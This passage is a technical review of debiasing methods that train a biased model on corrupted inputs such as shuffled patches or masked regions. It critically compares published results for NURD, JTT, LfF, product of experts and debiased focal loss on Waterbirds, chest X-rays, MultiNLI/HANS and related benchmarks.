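The last column is the most useful for comparing methods because multiplying all weights by the same number mainly changes the size of the training steps. If the nuisance matches the label 90% of the time, a ratio of 9 gives the two kinds of example equal total weight. The importance weights have this ratio if the biased model is calibrated, while JTT has it only if λ = 9.

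For LfF and the product of experts, the ratio changes as the main model learns. Once the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95, the LfF weights are 0.67 for the aligned example and 0.98 for the conflicting one, so LfF is much closer to ordinary training. The product's gradients are then about 0.006 and 0.32, a ratio of 55, so almost all of the remaining training signal comes from the conflicting example.

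### Very large weights

Importance weights have no upper limit. If the biased model gives the correct label a probability of 0.001, the example gets a weight of 500, so a single mislabelled image can distort a whole batch. LfF weights, focal weights and the product's gradients never exceed 1, and JTT weights never exceed λ.

Even moderate weights make training less stable. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², measures this as the number of unweighted examples that would give an equally stable average. With a nuisance that matches the label 90% of the time, the weights are 0.56 and 5, and 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of 360. With a 99% nuisance, the weights are 0.51 and 50, and the effective sample size falls to about 40.

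Calibrating the biased model removes extreme weights that come from over-confidence. A cap can limit the remaining extreme weights, but it leaves part of the spurious correlation in the data. For example, if the weight of 50 is capped at 10, a nuisance that predicts the right label in 99% of the original data still does so in 83% of the weighted data.

Another remedy is subsampling, which discards examples instead of weighting them. If the nuisance agrees with the label in 90% of examples, one would keep every bias-conflicting example and one in nine of the bias-aligned ones, which balances the data but leaves only 20% of it. Puli and colleagues cite evidence that subsampling makes models more robust than reweighting does. They note that it doesn't work when the nuisance is as detailed as the border of an image, because hardly any two images then belong to the same group. They suggest grouping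 examples by a summary of the nuisance that keeps all its information about the label. The biased model's predicted probabilities are such a summary, so one could group images with similar predictions and balance the labels within each group.

### Overfitting the upweighted examples

Like the biased model, the main model can memorise the exceptions to the spurious correlation instead of learning to recognise birds. Once its loss on every training example is close to zero, counting an example 100 times instead of once makes little difference.

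Upweighted examples are easy to memorise because they come up so often. In their Waterbirds experiments, Puli and colleagues used JTT to train the main model for 300 epochs, showing it each image in the error set 100 times per epoch, or 30,000 times in total. Following Liu and colleagues, they used a very low learning rate and a strong penalty on large network weights.

Such penalties and early stopping are the usual remedy, but they are hard to tune without some nuisance labels. Liu and colleagues found that tuning for average accuracy usually selected weaker penalties and longer training, because a model that relies on the background does well on average.

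Applying the correction to only a small part of the network may also help. Puli and colleagues mention methods that first train a large network in the ordinary way and then train a smaller model on the features it has learned. According to *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023), retraining just the last layer on held-out data with balanced groups can give results similar to those of group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and needs group labels for the whole training set. The last layer has far fewer parameters, so it is less able to memorise exceptions. Balancing the held-out data normally requires group labels, but example weights from a biased model could replace them if the corruption is good.

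### Lower accuracy on familiar data

In the example where the background matches the label 90% of the time and the bird's shape matches it 80% of the time, any training method that makes the model ignore the background lowers its accuracy on data like the training set by ten percentage points.

Experiments often show losses of this size. On new examples from the training distribution, the 2021 version of NURD scored 85% on Waterbirds and 75% on pneumonia, while ERM scored 91% and 89%. Liu and colleagues report that JTT's average accuracy was 4.2 points below that of the best method on each of their four datasets.

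Some of the drop in accuracy is avoidable, because it comes from correcting too strongly or from giving useful examples too little weight. One remedy is to add some of the ordinary training loss to the product-of-experts loss. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) compared the two versions on MultiNLI, using a very small BERT network as the biased model. The product-of-experts loss alone reduced accuracy on ordinary sentence pairs from 84.7% to 81.1% but raised it on HANS from 62.9% to 68.0%. With the ordinary loss added, the scores were 83.3% and 66.6%, so the main model regained more than half of the lost accuracy but gave up some of the improvement on HANS.

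### Does a correct biased prediction mean that an example is biased?

The main model can still learn from an example that the biased model classifies correctly. In the pair about the man who is asleep or awake, suppose the hypothesis were "the man is not asleep". A biased model could predict "contradiction" from the word "not", while the main model compares the two sentences. Amirkhani and Pilehvar argued in 2021 that the main model often does not follow the biased one on such examples, so discarding these examples wastes training data.

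This objection affects the five methods differently, and it is much stronger against debiased focal loss than against importance weighting. Importance weighting lowers the weight of bias-aligned examples only until the nuisance stops predicting the label, which doesn't require deciding whether any single example is biased. In the two-label example, bias-aligned examples still make up half of the weighted data. Debiased focal loss with γ = 2 leaves them only 10% of the total weight, although they are 90% of the examples.

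Modarressi and colleagues propose checking whether the two models use the same words. For each word in an example, they calculate how strongly it influences each model's prediction, using the gradient with respect to the numbers that represent the word. They then measure how similar the two patterns of influence are with a score ρ between 0 and 1. Apart from an adjustment to ρ, their loss is

ρ × (product-of-experts loss) + α(1 − ρ) × (ordinary loss),

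where α is a constant. If both models rely on "not", ρ is high and the biased model's correct prediction reduces the example's effect. If the main model relies on other words, the example counts almost as it would in ordinary training.

For FEVER, the biased model used only the claim. Compared with adding a fixed share of the ordinary loss, using the similarity score raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0% on the test set with misleading claims but lowered it from 86.1% to 85.5% on ordinary claims. Both differences are smaller than the variation between training runs, so the evidence that the similarity score helps is weak.

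The comparison is also less informative when the biased model sees only part of the input. With the claim-only model, Modarressi and colleagues could compare the influence of only the claim's words, so ρ did not measure how much the main model used the evidence passage. Shuffling keeps all the words, but the program would have to return each influence score to its word's original position before comparing the two models.

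## What the benchmark results show, and how corruption strength was chosen

Puli and colleagues tested corrupted inputs with four of these methods: importance weighting (NURD), product of experts, debiased focal loss and Just Train Twice (JTT). To stay close to the original papers, they mostly used each method's own tasks and measures, so the results are not directly comparable across methods.

| Method | Training data | Nuisance | Test | Runs |
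|---|---|---|---|---|
| NURD | Waterbirds, 3,020 images | Background | 800 images, correlation reversed | 10 |
| NURD | Chest X-rays, 18,000 images | Hospital | 1,000 images, correlation reversed | 10 |
| JTT | Waterbirds, 4,795 images | Background | Worst group among 5,794 images | No spread given |
| JTT | MultiNLI, 206,175 pairs | Negation in the hypothesis | Worst group among 123,712 pairs | No spread given |
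| Product of experts, debiased focal loss | MultiNLI, 392,000 pairs | Word overlap and two related cues | HANS, 30,000 pairs | 4 |

### Images with the correlation reversed

In NURD's version of Waterbirds, the background matches the bird in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. The X-rays come from two hospitals' collections, MIMIC and CheXpert. In training, 90% of the enlarged hearts are from MIMIC and 90% of the healthy ones are from CheXpert, and the test set reverses these proportions. A model that used only the background or the hospital would score 10% on the corresponding test.

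The next table gives the mean accuracy and its standard error. The share of the gap is each method's gain over ERM divided by the gain over ERM of the known-nuisance version, which used the background or hospital label for every training image.

| Biased model's input | Waterbirds | Share of gap | X-rays | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance labels | 87.2 ± 1.0% | 100% | 81.7 ± 0.3% | 100% |
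| Shuffled patches | 86.9 ± 1.2% | 98% | 77.0 ± 1.2% | 71% |
| Masked centre | 86.9 ± 1.7% | 98% | 78.7 ± 0.3% | 82% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5 ± 1.1% | 81% | 76.0 ± 0.6% | 65% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9 ± 1.1% | 98% | 71.0 ± 1.0% | 35% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0 ± 2.6% | 73% | 69.0 ± 1.9% | 23% |
| Random crop | 73.7 ± 2.0% | 30% | 59.9 ± 2.1% | −33% |
| None (ERM) | 68.0 ± 1.9% | 0% | 65.3 ± 1.1% | 0% |

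Some of these shares differ slightly from the published ones. Puli and colleagues report 99% instead of 98% for three corruptions on Waterbirds, 82% for the frequency filter, and 72% for shuffled X-rays. The 82% would be consistent with an accuracy of 83.8%, which the frequency filter reached at a setting they did not select.

The result for Gaussian noise is less certain because the 82.0% in the main Waterbirds table matches none of the four noise levels in the appendix, where the strongest noise scored 83.9%. That score would close 83% of the gap and slightly beat the frequency filter at every setting. The frequency filter, one of the four semantic corruptions, may therefore be no better than Gaussian noise on Waterbirds.

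On Waterbirds, shuffling and nuisance labels differ by 0.3 points with a standard error of about 1.6, so the results don't show which is better. Shuffling beats ERM by about eight standard errors, which is very unlikely to be chance. It beats noise corruption by 4.9 points in the main table and 3.0 in the appendix, both less than two standard errors.

On the X-rays, masking is 3.0 points less accurate than using nuisance labels, and shuffling is 4.7 points less accurate. Both gaps are well beyond the variation between runs, probably because the corruptions destroyed some evidence of the hospital or left some of the heart visible. All ten runs used the same training and test images, so the standard errors cover only the randomness of training. With 1,000 test images, sampling adds about 1.3 points of uncertainty to each accuracy, although part of this cancels when comparing methods on the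 same images. The choice of disease also matters, since Puli and colleagues replaced pneumonia, the task in the original NURD paper, with enlarged hearts because pneumonia detection was poor even with nuisance labels.

A model can also score well on a reversed test set by overcorrecting. One that always predicted the opposite of what the background suggests would score 90% on this test, more than the known-nuisance version does. A score near 87% therefore does not prove that a model ignores the background. Accuracy on images like the training set would help rule out overcorrection, but the published tables for these experiments don't include it.

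### Worst-group results with Just Train Twice

A model that overcorrects by predicting against the background has low worst-group accuracy, because it fails on the groups where the background indicates the correct label. In the next table, the shuffled units are 14-pixel patches for Waterbirds and single words for MultiNLI.

| Biased model's input | Waterbirds, worst group | MultiNLI, worst group | MultiNLI, average |
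|---|---|---|---|
| Intact (plain JTT) | 86.5% | 71.3% | 79.1% |
| Shuffled | 89.0% | 74.3% | 79.7% |
| Masked centre or premise | 88.2% | 72.1% | 79.9% |
| Low frequencies removed | 87.2% | | |
| Bright pixels removed | 87.0% | | |
| Random crop | 75.0% | | |
| Gaussian noise | 71.0% | | |
| None (ERM) | 72.0% | 67.9% | 82.4% |

These experiments don't include a known-nuisance version of JTT. The closest comparison is group DRO, which uses group labels for the whole training set. Liu and colleagues report that group DRO reaches worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 77.7% on MultiNLI. Shuffling increases the share of the gap to group DRO that JTT closes, from 75% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 35% to 65% on MultiNLI.

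The gains over ERM are large, but those over plain JTT are hard to judge without error bars. If waterbirds are as common in the test set as in training, each waterbird group has about 650 images. The 2.5-point gain from shuffling would then amount to about 16 images, and the 0.5-point gain from removing bright pixels to about three. ERM's worst group on MultiNLI, neutral pairs with a negation word, is also small, at about 1% of the data, or some 1,200 test pairs.

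Puli and colleagues reran plain JTT on MultiNLI with the settings published by Liu and colleagues and got 71.3%, compared with the published 72.6%. They suspect that the random seed explains the difference, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary between runs. Premise masking and shuffling two- or three-word pieces scored between 71.9% and 72.1%, better than the rerun but worse than the published result. Only shuffling single words (74.3%) and shuffling four-word pieces (73.4%) beat both.

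Liu and colleagues reached 88.6% on Waterbirds without corruption by updating the error set every 50 epochs, which almost matches the result from shuffling. Corruption had a larger lead over plain JTT when the background was less predictive, so the case for using it is stronger there.

### Small differences on HANS

HANS tests three nuisances that tend to occur with entailment. The hypothesis may take all its words from the premise, repeat an unbroken run of words from it, or match a complete phrase in the premise's grammatical structure. The models train on MultiNLI, and for HANS the labels "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "not entailment".

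| Biased model's input | Product of experts | Debiased focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| Known nuisances | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 69.3 ± 0.2% |
| Shuffled three-word pieces | 66.7 ± 1.5% | 68.4 ± 1.5% |
| Hypothesis only | 64.5 ± 1.9% | 65.2 ± 0.7% |
| None (ERM) | 63.6 ± 1.1% | 63.6 ± 1.1% |

The figure after ± here is the standard deviation across four runs, whereas for NURD it is the standard error of the mean, so the two aren't comparable. For shuffled Waterbirds images, NURD's standard error of 1.2 over ten runs corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.8.

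Shuffling closes 84% of the gap for debiased focal loss. For the product of experts, the figure is 115%, but it is not very informative because the whole gap is only 2.7 points. The 0.4-point lead over known nuisances is about half its standard error. Both shuffled versions still seem to beat ERM. Premise masking closes 33% and 28% of the gaps, and its one-standard-deviation ranges overlap with ERM's, as do the ranges for some other sizes of shuffled piece.

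Four runs are a small sample for HANS, because accuracy on it can vary widely between runs of the same model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI. Their accuracies on ordinary pairs ranged only from 83.6% to 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on pairs where the hypothesis swapped the subject and object of the premise, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor".

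Those differences arose in fine-tuning, the final stage of training on sentence pairs, and pretraining adds more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that two fine-tuned models agreed on 88.3% of the HANS pairs without entailment when they shared a pretraining run, and on 81.9% when they did not. If all four runs of each method started from the same pretrained BERT, as is usual, their spread understates how much the result could change with a different pretrained BERT.

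The known-nuisance scores used for comparison on HANS also come from different experiments. Puli and colleagues took them from Mahabadi and colleagues, whose ERM model scored 61.9%, while the ERM model in Puli and colleagues' experiments scored 63.6%. Mahabadi and colleagues obtained the known-nuisance scores without tuning on HANS, but Puli and colleagues used HANS examples to choose the size of the shuffled pieces. When Mahabadi and colleagues did tune debiased focal loss on HANS, it reached 71.95%. Shuffling closes only 57% of the gap between ERM and that score. The tuned score is somewhat inflated, however, because the tuning followed earlier work that selected models on the test set.

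Mahabadi and colleagues also tested biased models that saw only the hypothesis, which amounts to premise masking. The main models scored 60.4% and 60.6% on HANS, slightly below ERM. The small gains from premise masking in the later experiments are therefore doubtful.

### Little or no gain on other language tests

Puli and colleagues tested the MultiNLI-trained models on ANLI and on the counterfactual data of Kaushik and colleagues. ANLI consists of sentence pairs that people wrote in three successive rounds to mislead language models. In the counterfactual data, people had revised either the premise or the hypothesis of each pair, and the table gives the average over these two kinds of revision.

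| Model | ANLI, round 1 | ANLI, round 2 | ANLI, round 3 | Counterfactual pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 23.1% | 28.2% | 29.8% | 68.8% |
| Product of experts, known nuisances | 23.5% | 27.8% | 29.8% | 68.8% |
| Product of experts, shuffled | 24.8% | 29.2% | 30.4% | 68.4% |
| Product of experts, hypothesis only | 23.6% | 27.3% | 29.8% | 68.6% |
| Debiased focal loss, known nuisances | 23.7% | 27.8% | 30.4% | 68.4% |
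| Debiased focal loss, shuffled | 24.9% | 29.0% | 29.9% | 65.5% |
| Debiased focal loss, hypothesis only | 22.3% | 27.7% | 29.3% | 69.3% |

On ANLI, Puli and colleagues found statistically significant gains in three of twelve comparisons between corruption and ERM: the shuffled product of experts in rounds 1 and 2, and shuffled debiased focal loss in round 1. The paper mentions no correction for multiple comparisons. The largest gain is 1.8 points, and every model scored below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

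On the counterfactual pairs, no corruption clearly improved on ERM. Shuffled debiased focal loss, the best corrupted version on HANS, lost 3.3 points, well outside the spread between runs. The paper compares these models mainly with a BERT model that was trained on the counterfactual data and scored 66.2%. That is an easy standard to meet, since the BERT model had about 7,000 training examples instead of 400,000, as the paper notes.

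The known-nuisance versions did not improve on ERM here either. Relying on the nuisances that HANS tests may not lower accuracy on the counterfactual pairs, in which case no biased model of this kind could have helped. That doesn't explain the 3.3-point loss. Three-word pieces preserve much of a sentence's meaning, so the biased model may have learned semantic features that debiased focal loss then discouraged in the main model, but this explanation is untested.

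### Sensitivity to the strength of the corruption

The published appendix gives results for every strength. The next table shows the lowest and highest test accuracy across the four settings of each corruption.

| Corruption | NURD, Waterbirds | NURD, X-rays | JTT, Waterbirds (worst group) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled patches | 82.5–86.9% | 74.3–77.0% | 88.9–89.3% |
| Masked centre | 86.2–86.9% | 73.6–78.7% | 86.2–88.2% |
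| Low frequencies removed | 80.3–83.8% | 71.3–76.0% | 82.5–87.2% |
| Bright pixels removed | 81.2–86.9% | 57.1–71.0% | 69.1–87.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 74.1–83.9% | 62.3–69.0% | 0–71.0% |
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% | 72.0% |

Patch size matters surprisingly little. With JTT, squares of 7, 14, 28 and 56 pixels gave 89.3%, 89.0%, 88.9% and 89.1%. With NURD, 56-pixel squares gave 84.9%, slightly more than the 82.5% from 28-pixel squares. Yet in the leakage test, images shuffled in 56-pixel squares kept 64% of the full image's margin over chance, compared with 22% for 14-pixel squares.

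When the background is a strong cue in the training data, shuffling may only need to make the bird harder for the biased model to use than the background, without hiding the bird completely. Some corruption is still necessary. When Puli and colleagues gave NURD's biased model intact images, the main model scored below 70%, little better than ERM. They did not run NURD with 112-pixel squares, so it is unclear at what size the benefit disappears.

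Mask size has a clearer effect on X-rays than on Waterbirds. On X-rays, accuracy fell from 78.7% with the largest mask to 78.3%, 77.2% and then 73.6% as the mask shrank. The smallest mask leaves part of the heart visible. In Waterbirds, where the background surrounds the bird, all four masks gave nearly the same result with NURD.

Intensity filtering is much riskier. On X-rays, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 68.0%, 62.0% and 57.1%, and the last two are worse than ERM. High thresholds leave behind a dark silhouette of the heart, which could explain the decline. With JTT on Waterbirds, by contrast, the threshold of 0.1 gave the worst result (69.1%) and 0.4 the best (87.0%). The lowest threshold may have erased most of the background along with the bird.

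On Waterbirds, the frequency filter also helped NURD more when it removed more frequencies, and JTT more when it removed fewer. JTT beat its plain version only with the mildest filter. The two methods used different versions of the dataset, so the difference could come from the data or the method. Either way, a strength that works in one experiment is not a safe default for another.

Several of the best strengths were at the end of the range tested. The largest mask performed best in all three image experiments, and the lowest intensity threshold performed best on X-rays. A wider search might have found better settings.

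The worst results came from JTT with Gaussian noise. At three of the four noise levels, worst-group accuracy was 0%, meaning the main model misclassified every image in at least one group. This would happen if the model always gave the same answer. The result confirms that a bad corruption can make JTT harmful rather than just unhelpful.

For text, the best size of shuffled piece depended on the nuisance. On HANS, two- and three-word pieces worked best with debiased focal loss, at 68.5% and 68.4%, compared with 66.5% for single words and 65.0% for four-word pieces. Longer pieces preserve some of the unbroken word sequences that HANS uses to mislead models. For JTT on MultiNLI, where the nuisance is a single negation word, shuffling single words worked best.

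### Validation data still contain nuisance information

The corruption-based models were all trained without nuisance labels, but in each experiment Puli and colleagues chose the corruption strength using validation data that reflected knowledge of the nuisance.

For JTT, the corruption strength was chosen for the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels. The same labels were used to decide when to stop training. For NURD, the nuisance and the label were correlated in the validation images as they were in training, so the validation images were weighted to make the two independent. This requires knowing the background or hospital for each validation image. In Waterbirds, the 10% of images with a mismatched background get half the total weight, so about 76 of the 756 validation images determine half the score.

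NURD's validation set is hard to build without such records. Its weights could come from the biased model instead, but then each corruption would be evaluated using weights derived from that same corruption. For example, if the corruption replaced every image with a blank one and the labels were balanced, all validation images would get equal weights, and a main model that relied on the background would score well.

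For HANS, Puli and colleagues chose the size of the pieces by average accuracy on 1,000 examples from the HANS training set. These examples do not overlap with the test set and need no separate nuisance labels, but they were designed to expose the same three nuisances as the test set. Mahabadi and colleagues treat such data as unavailable in their main experiments, because in practice one may not know in advance how the test data will differ from the training data.

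The method therefore works without nuisance labels for training, but the published results do not show that it works without any knowledge of the nuisance. The number of labels can be small. When Liu and colleagues cut the validation set for plain JTT on Waterbirds to a tenth of its size, or 119 images, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. More importantly, someone has to know which nuisance to label. A corruption strength that works well for a recorded nuisance, such as the background, may destroy an unrecorded one, such as camera type.

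For shuffling and masking, strength might not need much tuning. With NURD, even the worst patch or mask size beat ERM by at least 14 points on Waterbirds and 8 points on the X-rays. Someone who chose a size using only knowledge of the bird or the heart would probably have gained most of the benefit. This argument is weaker for JTT, because Puli and colleagues also took its learning rate, penalty and upweighting factor from Liu and colleagues, who had tuned them with group labels. It also doesn't help someone choose between shuffling and intensity filtering when they don't know what the nuisance looks like.

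### Does "no corruption" set a floor?

To avoid choosing a harmful corruption, Puli and colleagues propose including the original method, without corruption, among the options compared in validation. Validation should then rule out any corruption that performs worse than the original method. For JTT, this would guarantee at least the performance of plain JTT. Liu and colleagues make a similar argument about JTT and ERM, which are identical when the upweighting factor is 1, but they add that the validation set must be large enough.

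That condition matters because the guarantee strictly applies only to the validation score. Suppose plain JTT has a true worst-group accuracy of 86.5% and a corrupted version has 84.5%. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which about 140 should be waterbirds on land. If the worst group is that size and the two models make independent errors, the corrupted version will score higher about one time in three. The models' errors actually overlap, which makes the comparison more reliable, but testing many corruptions and strengths makes it more likely that one will score well by chance. In a validation set of 60 images, only about seven would be waterbirds on land.

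The validation data must also reflect the shift. If the safeguard uses average accuracy, it can select the wrong model, because a corruption that makes the main model ignore the background will lower its score on data where the background is useful. Liu and colleagues found that tuning JTT for average instead of worst-group accuracy cut its worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 81.1% to 40.6%. Measuring worst-group accuracy requires nuisance labels, so the safeguard is weakest for the users who most need it, those without such labels.

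The guaranteed minimum performance also depends on the method. Plain JTT already performs well on Waterbirds, so its minimum is useful. For NURD, "no corruption" means training the biased model on intact images. The resulting main model scored below 70%, so NURD's minimum is hardly better than a guarantee of ERM's performance.

### A product-of-experts study from 2026

Other researchers have also used corrupted inputs, including Kuang and colleagues in their method Debias in Destruction. More recently, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) tested premise masking rather than shuffling, using a biased model that sees only the hypothesis. The biased and main models are both versions of ELECTRA-small, a language model with 14 million parameters, and both train on SNLI.

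Despite its name, the method doesn't multiply the two models' predictions. It weights each example by

w = 1 / (c^λ + ε),

where c is the highest probability that the biased model gives to any label, λ is 1.5 and ε is a small constant. It then divides the weights by their average.

This weighting differs from the methods that Puli and colleagues tested because it does not depend on the correct label. If the biased model confidently predicts "contradiction" from the word "nobody", the example gets a low weight whether or not the prediction is right. Examples that contradict the nuisance therefore lose as much weight as those that follow it, even though they are the most useful for correcting the main model's reliance on it. In theory, the best main model is the same as under ordinary training, because a weight that depends only on the input does not change how often each label goes with that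 input. Any benefit must come from changing which examples a limited model fits best.

Mathew reports 89.10% accuracy on ordinary SNLI test pairs, compared with 89.30% for standard training. The share of predictions that agree with the biased model fell from 49.85% to 45.00%. The drop is a modest sign of less reliance on the hypothesis, but agreement is an indirect measure because even a perfect classifier would agree with the biased model whenever the biased model was right.

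The study gives two accuracies for the hypothesis-only model, 57.7% and 45.8%. If all the figures come from the same test set, the model used for the agreement figures cannot have 57.7% accuracy. It and the model with 89.1% accuracy would both be right on at least 46.8% of examples, but they agree on only 45.0%. An accuracy of 45.8% is possible, but it would make this a weak biased model. The hypothesis-only models of Feng and colleagues and of Srikanth and Rudinger reached 70% on the same dataset, so this one probably missed much of the nuisance.

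The study's example weights are also inconsistent with its formula. The study lists a weight of 2.74 for an example with a confidence of 0.38 and 0.27 for one with 0.91, a ratio of about 10. The formula gives a ratio of at most 3.7 for these confidences, and at most 5.2 for any two examples when there are three labels.

Mathew did not test the models on HANS. On 150 SNLI test pairs with a negation word and high word overlap, accuracy rose from 78.9% to 82.7%, a difference of about six pairs. The study does not report how much results varied between training runs, and its comparison of λ values is a simulation. It provides only weak evidence that premise masking makes a model more robust, and none about shuffling, which did better in Puli and colleagues' experiments.

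## Comparing corrupted inputs with other sources of a biased model

Someone without nuisance labels can build a biased model in several ways, so corrupting its inputs has to outperform both those alternatives and ERM. The fairest tests change only the source of the biased model and keep the data, the training method and the rules for choosing settings the same. Few published comparisons do this.

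### Intact and corrupted inputs in the same method

When Puli and colleagues ran such a test with NURD on Waterbirds, the main model scored below 70% with intact images, little better than ERM, and 86.9% with shuffled patches.

The biased model may have learned the bird as well as the background, which would push the main model towards chance. Alternatively, it may have memorised its training images, which would leave the main model close to ERM. The published figure is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show which happened.

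JTT copes much better with intact images, and on the original Waterbirds corruption adds only 0.5 to 2.5 points to its worst-group accuracy.

The advantage is larger when the spurious correlation is weaker. Puli and colleagues made another version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts the label only 75% of the time, and a model can use the bird to reach more than 85% accuracy in every group.

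| Biased model's input | Worst-group accuracy, weaker correlation | Difference from plain JTT | Same difference on the original Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked centre | 85.2% | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| Shuffled patches | 84.6% | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.2% | +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Bright pixels removed | 83.0% | +4.4 | +0.5 |
| Intact (plain JTT) | 78.6% | 0 | 0 |
| Random crop | 76.2% | −2.4 | −11.5 |
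| Gaussian noise | 75.9% | −2.7 | −15.5 |
| None (ERM) | 76.1% | −2.5 | −14.5 |

Plain JTT beat ERM by 14.5 points on the original data but by only 2.5 here, where the bird is a better clue than the background. An ERM model is likely to learn the bird in this case, so many of its errors are probably on birds that are hard to recognise, and giving those images more weight does little to weaken the link with the background. A biased model whose inputs hide the bird's shape still has to use the background, even if it is a poor clue.

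Cropping and noise did no better than ERM, so not every disturbance of the image produces the gain. The results have no error bars, and both versions of JTT still used group labels for tuning.

### Nuisances that affect only some examples

A spurious correlation can also be strong but rare. Kuang and colleagues separate these two properties. The bias magnitude of a feature value a, such as a water background, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the overall label frequencies and the frequencies among examples with that value:

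Σ_y P(y) log [P(y) / P(y | a)].

Bias magnitude is zero when the feature carries no information about the label. Bias prevalence is the share of examples whose feature value has a bias magnitude above some threshold.

In the original Waterbirds dataset, the magnitude, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.96 for water and 0.43 for land. Both exceed a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 100%. Using P(y | a) alone would be misleading because 77% of the training images show landbirds, so even an irrelevant feature would seem to predict "landbird" 77% of the time.

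Real nuisances often have low prevalence because the absence of a rare feature barely changes the probability of the label. Suppose skateboards appear in 2% of photographs and raise the probability that the person is a man by 30 percentage points. Since the overall share of men is fixed, the absence of a skateboard lowers that probability by only 30 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.6 points, so nearly all the photographs are bias-neutral.

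Kuang and colleagues prove a general version of this for two labels and a feature with two values. Both values can predict the label almost perfectly only if the feature is about as common as the label it goes with. Waterbirds nearly meets this condition by design, since water appears in 26% of its training images and waterbirds in 23%.

#### Why bias-neutral examples lose their weight

When most examples are bias-neutral, a biased model trained on intact images learns the target from those examples. Learning from Failure (LfF) weights each example by the biased model's share of the two models' total loss, so it then gives the bias-neutral examples little weight.

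Suppose there are ten labels and the main model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 on a neutral example, in which no nuisance predicts the label. If the biased model has learned the target and gives the correct label 0.95, the example's weight is 0.051/(0.051 + 0.105), or 0.33. If corruption leaves the biased model guessing, it gives the correct label 0.1 and the weight rises to 0.96, so the main model can learn from the example.

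Kuang and colleagues call this remedy Debias in Destruction. It adds very little computing time.

### Gains over older methods and over ERM

Kuang and colleagues tested this on two artificial datasets. One contains handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The other, Corrupted CIFAR10, contains small photographs of ten kinds of object, and its nuisance is the type of damage to the image. They varied how strongly the nuisance predicted the label and how many of its values were predictive.

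The table shows accuracy on bias-conflicting test examples, averaged over three runs. Where there is no spurious correlation, it shows overall accuracy.

| Data | Nuisance values linked to a label | ERM | LfF, intact | LfF, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | All ten, 98% of the time | 48.5% | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Digits | One, 98% of the time | 85.2% | 58.0% | 90.5% |
| Digits | All ten, 50% of the time | 91.1% | 68.4% | 91.0% |
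| Digits | None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |
| Photographs | All ten, 98% of the time | 29.4% | 35.3% | 37.1% |
| Photographs | One, 98% of the time | 55.9% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Photographs | All ten, 50% of the time | 62.5% | 55.0% | 62.0% |
| Photographs | None | 67.9% | 52.0% | 57.3% |

Shuffling improved LfF in every row, by up to 32.6 points. But ERM was still better in five of the eight rows.

Kuang and colleagues tested three other methods. DisEnt separates semantic features from nuisances inside the network and swaps them between examples. BiasEnsemble, which they combined with LfF and with DisEnt, removes likely bias-conflicting examples before the biased model trains.

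We can compare the four methods with ERM on bias-conflicting examples in six settings with a spurious correlation, for 24 comparisons in total. With intact inputs, the methods beat ERM in eight, all in the settings where every colour or type of damage was a strong clue. With shuffled inputs, they beat it in twelve, and the four extra wins all came from the digits with one strongly biased colour. In the other settings, corruption mostly undid harm that the two-model method had caused.

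Kuang and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much information shuffling destroys. A digit is recognisable only by its shape, whereas a photographed object also has texture and colour, which partly survive shuffling.

The setting with ten weakly biased colours is described as low in prevalence, but if the digits are equally common, each of those colours has a magnitude of about 0.37, so a threshold of 0.1 would count every example as biased. That setting therefore tests weak correlations rather than bias-neutral examples.

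Accuracy on bias-conflicting examples can also hide overcorrection. On the digits with one biased colour, DisEnt with BiasEnsemble and shuffling scored 89.3% on bias-conflicting examples but only 32.0% on bias-aligned ones, where ERM scored 99.3%. The main model had apparently learned to treat the colour as evidence against the digit it usually appears with. Without shuffling, DisEnt with BiasEnsemble still scored only 41.8% on bias-aligned examples, so shuffling worsened an existing problem.

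#### A biased model that sees nothing

A comparison of corruption strengths gives another reason for caution. It used LfF on the photographs with one strongly biased type of damage.

| Biased model's input | Bias-conflicting accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 47.7% | 54.2% |
| Shuffled single pixels | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Shuffled 2-pixel squares | 51.1% | 55.3% |
| Shuffled 4-pixel squares | 49.4% | 55.4% |
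| Shuffled 8-pixel squares | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Shuffled 16-pixel squares | 49.7% | 53.7% |
| 8-pixel central mask | 45.2% | 51.6% |
| 16-pixel central mask | 47.3% | 50.9% |
| 24-pixel central mask | 49.0% | 52.6% |
| 32-pixel central mask | 52.4% | 55.8% |

The images are 32 pixels wide, so the largest mask presumably covers the whole image. It still gave better results than the intact images, every smaller mask and every kind of shuffling except shuffling 8-pixel squares. Some of the benefit of corruption here therefore seems to come from disabling a harmful biased model rather than from isolating the nuisance. The main results use shuffled 8-pixel squares, which did best in this comparison by a wide margin.

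A blank input also does not make LfF equivalent to ERM, which scored 55.9% and 65.1% on the two measures. With ten equally common labels, the biased model's loss would then be about 2.3 on every example. An example with a main-model loss of 0.1 would get a weight of 0.96, and one with a loss of 4.6 would get 0.33. LfF would thus give the least weight to the examples with the highest main-model loss, which may explain why it scores lower than ERM on unbiased photographs even with corruption.

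#### Waterbirds and less artificial data

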